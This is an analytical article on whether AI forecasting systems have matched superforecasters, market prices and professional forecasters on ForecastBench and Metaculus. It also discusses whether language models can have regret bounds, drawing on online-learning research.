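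The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final answer. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

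A high p-value means only that the data don't distinguish two forecasters, so one may still be better. The human data here are limited. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, yet those questions made up half of their overall score. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that comparing 2024 forecasts with 2026 ones requires a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time.

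The earlier trend makes parity plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, equal to about one year of progress for language models. The institute projected a tie in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the contest was unfair to the AI systems, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection applies less to Cassi, which also combines several models. But an AI that ties with the median of 39 superforecasters would probably beat most of them individually.

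The institute planned to have superforecasters answer a new set of questions in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared as of 5 December. For now, the parity finding compares AI systems from 2026 with forecasts that 39 people made on one day in 2024.

### Behind the market price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed ForecastBench in August, comparing entries with the market price. The organisers normally give forecasters a recent price with each market question. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably did better.

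A program that copies the price has zero regret against it, whatever happens. This relative guarantee is proved and takes no forecasting skill, yet most entries would have scored better by copying the price. On the leaderboard's scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, the institute's own baseline models, for example, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so their changes to it lowered their score overall.

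The table shows average Brier scores relative to the market price on the day forecasts were due. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to clearly beating the market.

| Forecaster | Difference from the market (negative is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Copier of the price shown with the question | +0.0076 | Not given |

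Both intervals lie below zero, but with 527 tests, some entries will look better than the market by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, we would expect about two to look significantly better by luck, which is the number that did.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on market questions, which probably included many of those in the reanalysis.

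Dominus writes that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown. This headline result also needs correcting, because the 527 tests used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. The newer price is a reasonable benchmark, since an AI with web access could have looked it up. But if the usual gap between the two prices applied to Cassi's questions, its lead would be about 0.030 against the older price instead of 0.022. The tests therefore don't establish that nobody beat the price they were shown. In a simpler comparison, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, or 75%, scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

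The July and August findings can both be true because they compare AI systems with different rivals. The July finding compares a few top systems with the superforecasters, and the intervals for Cassi and the superforecasters overlap almost completely. It also includes dataset questions, which the August analysis leaves out. The superforecasters beat the market by only 0.0173 a question, or about 1 point over 57 questions, which one confident mistake could erase. An AI can therefore tie with the superforecasters without clearly beating the market.

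*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, similarly finds from 25 rounds of ForecastBench that frontier models added almost no information to the market price, while the superforecasters added far more. The superforecaster data again come from the single round in 2024.

Some developers nevertheless report large profits from betting against market prices. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This could be true even if no AI beats the price on ForecastBench, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question. But developers whose bots lost money have less reason to report their results.

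### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied to the parity finding. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but outsiders can check several of its objections.

Good Judgment first objects that the institute compared people who forecast once, largely alone, with AI systems that developers keep improving. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The objection seems fair, because the parity finding is only about superforecasters working in this restricted way, and a team that keeps updating would be a stronger rival.

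Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are too easy to answer from databases. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is less data. An AI could match superforecasters on the first kind of question but not on the second.

Its third objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. This is suspicious, but it doesn't show how the current top systems work. The superforecasters also saw market prices and mentioned them in some of their written explanations.

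A *Financial Times* test cited by Good Judgment compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to one of its explanations, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that the superforecasters did better. For example, they put the probability of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s.

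If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters gained only 0.0064 on the Brier score by being certain. They would need many such decisions to establish a lead, and a forecaster who says 100% has an infinite log loss if she is wrong even once.

Good Judgment added that professional forecasters on Metaculus had led AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. Metaculus has since published results for two more seasons, in which the professionals' lead almost disappeared.

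### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid two of the problems with ForecastBench. Ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer new questions each season, and the bots can't see their forecasts. The organisers choose the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions. For yes-or-no questions, they then compare the median forecast of those bots with the Pros' median. In spring 2026, the two teams had 99 questions in common.

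The comparison uses log loss. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is the Pros' log loss minus the bots' log loss, multiplied by 100, so a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
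| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Suppose the Pros give 70% to something that then happens. A score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so these results are no reason to think the Pros were better. The change since spring is also too small to be significant. The large improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026.

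A different choice of teams would have changed the result. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because a median counts weak bots as much as strong ones. Hedge would gradually shift weight away from the weak bots, but one season is too short for its guarantee to help much. Even the better limit for the Brier score, half of ln K, is about 2.8 for 274 experts, or 0.028 a question over 100 questions, which is more than Cassi's lead over the market.

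Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and bots compete individually on about 50 questions. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. Winning a large contest with so few questions takes luck as well as skill, so this result is consistent with the Pros' narrow lead in FutureEval.

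### Questions outside the tests

Most of the evidence is about fairly ordinary questions that resolve soon. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins the next election. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than superforecasters at these questions, but didn't yet have a good measurement.

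On other questions, people and AI systems may agree and still be wrong. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise doesn't prove that 5% was wrong, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a shared bias. An AI with the same bias as the superforecasters could have zero regret against them on every such question.

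Agreement is also the only measure we have for questions about the distant future, because nobody can score the answers yet. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The systems' answers were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%.

### Do language models have a regret bound?

A benchmark record gives a forecaster's regret on the questions it answered, whereas a regret bound limits its regret on every possible sequence of outcomes. Cassi's average lead of 0.022 over the market is a benchmark record, so it is some evidence about next year's questions but doesn't rule out Cassi falling far behind the market on them.

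A user could combine Cassi's forecasts with the market price using the method of Perdomo and Recht described earlier. If each outcome is known before the next forecast, the combined forecast's total Brier score would exceed that of the better of the two by at most 0.35, or 0.00035 a question over 1,000 questions. But this guarantee comes from the combining method, so it would hold even if a random number generator replaced Cassi.

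*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models without such help by having them choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options. After each round, the model received the loss that each option would have produced. The losses followed a pattern in some runs, changed arbitrarily in others, and came from games against other models in others.

In many of these runs, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does with Hedge. But Park and colleagues also found simple cases where this didn't hold for GPT-4, an advanced model at the time. They declined to say whether language models have vanishing regret in general, and no experiment could prove that they do.

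Park and colleagues suggest a reason for the good results. Under certain assumptions about the people whose decisions appear in the training data, a model that imitates them behaves like an algorithm called follow the perturbed leader. This algorithm adds random noise to each option's record and then picks the option that looks best. The noise makes the algorithm harder for an opponent to exploit than one that always picks the option with the best record.

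A model's regret may also depend on what its prompt includes. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies this in a game in which several copies of a model repeatedly choose routes. A full written history soon becomes too long, so whoever writes the prompt has to choose what to leave out. An agent that sees only its own past moves may struggle to work out what the others are doing. A model that has low regret when the past is presented one way may therefore not have it when the past is presented another way.

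Developers can also train a model directly to have low regret. Park and colleagues did this without needing anyone to label the right choices, and the training helped in the cases where GPT-4 had failed. They also proved that such training can produce a standard algorithm with a regret bound in a very small network. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the approach to swap regret, the measure described earlier for a doctor choosing among treatments. The paper still describes minimising regret as an unsolved problem for current language models, but it cites tests of models that nobody had adapted to the task.

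### Why predicting the next word isn't enough

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training doesn't guarantee low regret. Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from some source. The same training works for other sequences, such as wet and dry days. If a model has learned a source perfectly and new sequences come from that source, someone who always makes the best bet given its forecasts has expected regret of zero or less.

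If an opponent chooses the sequence, this bettor can do badly because her bets are predictable. Randomising them doesn't always help. For example, a model trained in a climate where a wet day almost always follows a dry one could keep predicting rain every day through a long drought. A bettor who randomised but mostly followed its forecasts would be wrong nearly every time, while one who always bet on dry weather would be right.

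A much simpler predictor avoids this problem. It adds one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day to the record, then forecasts the fraction of wet days. After seven wet days out of ten, it gives rain a probability of 8/12, or 67%. Mohri and colleagues show that betting on these forecasts with a suitable amount of randomness is almost the same as using Hedge, so it has a regret bound.

They also prove that any next-token predictor has a low-regret version that gives almost identical predictions on sequences from the original source, if the model can see the whole sequence so far. One way to build this version is to follow the original model until its regret is larger than chance could plausibly explain, then switch to the simpler predictor.

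A model that can use only a limited number of recent tokens may lack information about its earlier errors. Mohri and colleagues prove that for some sources, no model with the same limit can both stay close to the original model and have low regret. Letting the repaired model use more of the earlier tokens solves the problem. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 extra tokens would reduce its regret to about 0.01 per round. In experiments, small networks of the kind used in language models learned repaired versions of simple predictors.

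So developers could give a language model a proved bound, possibly without making its ordinary predictions much worse. But this bound compares the model with the best single action in hindsight, such as betting on dry weather every day, which is a much weaker benchmark than a superforecaster or a market price.

Christiano expects neural networks to obey something like a regret bound in practice, provided developers retrain them when conditions change. The tests of GPT-4 don't settle whether he is right, because they involved no retraining. The model could adapt only by reading the history in its prompt.

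When somebody asked which hypotheses such a network would compete with, he said there was no explicit set. He meant roughly that if a model can learn to do something, it will end up doing about as well as a hypothesis that does it. This may describe training well, but without a stated comparison class, nobody can calculate the limit or tell when a network has exceeded it.
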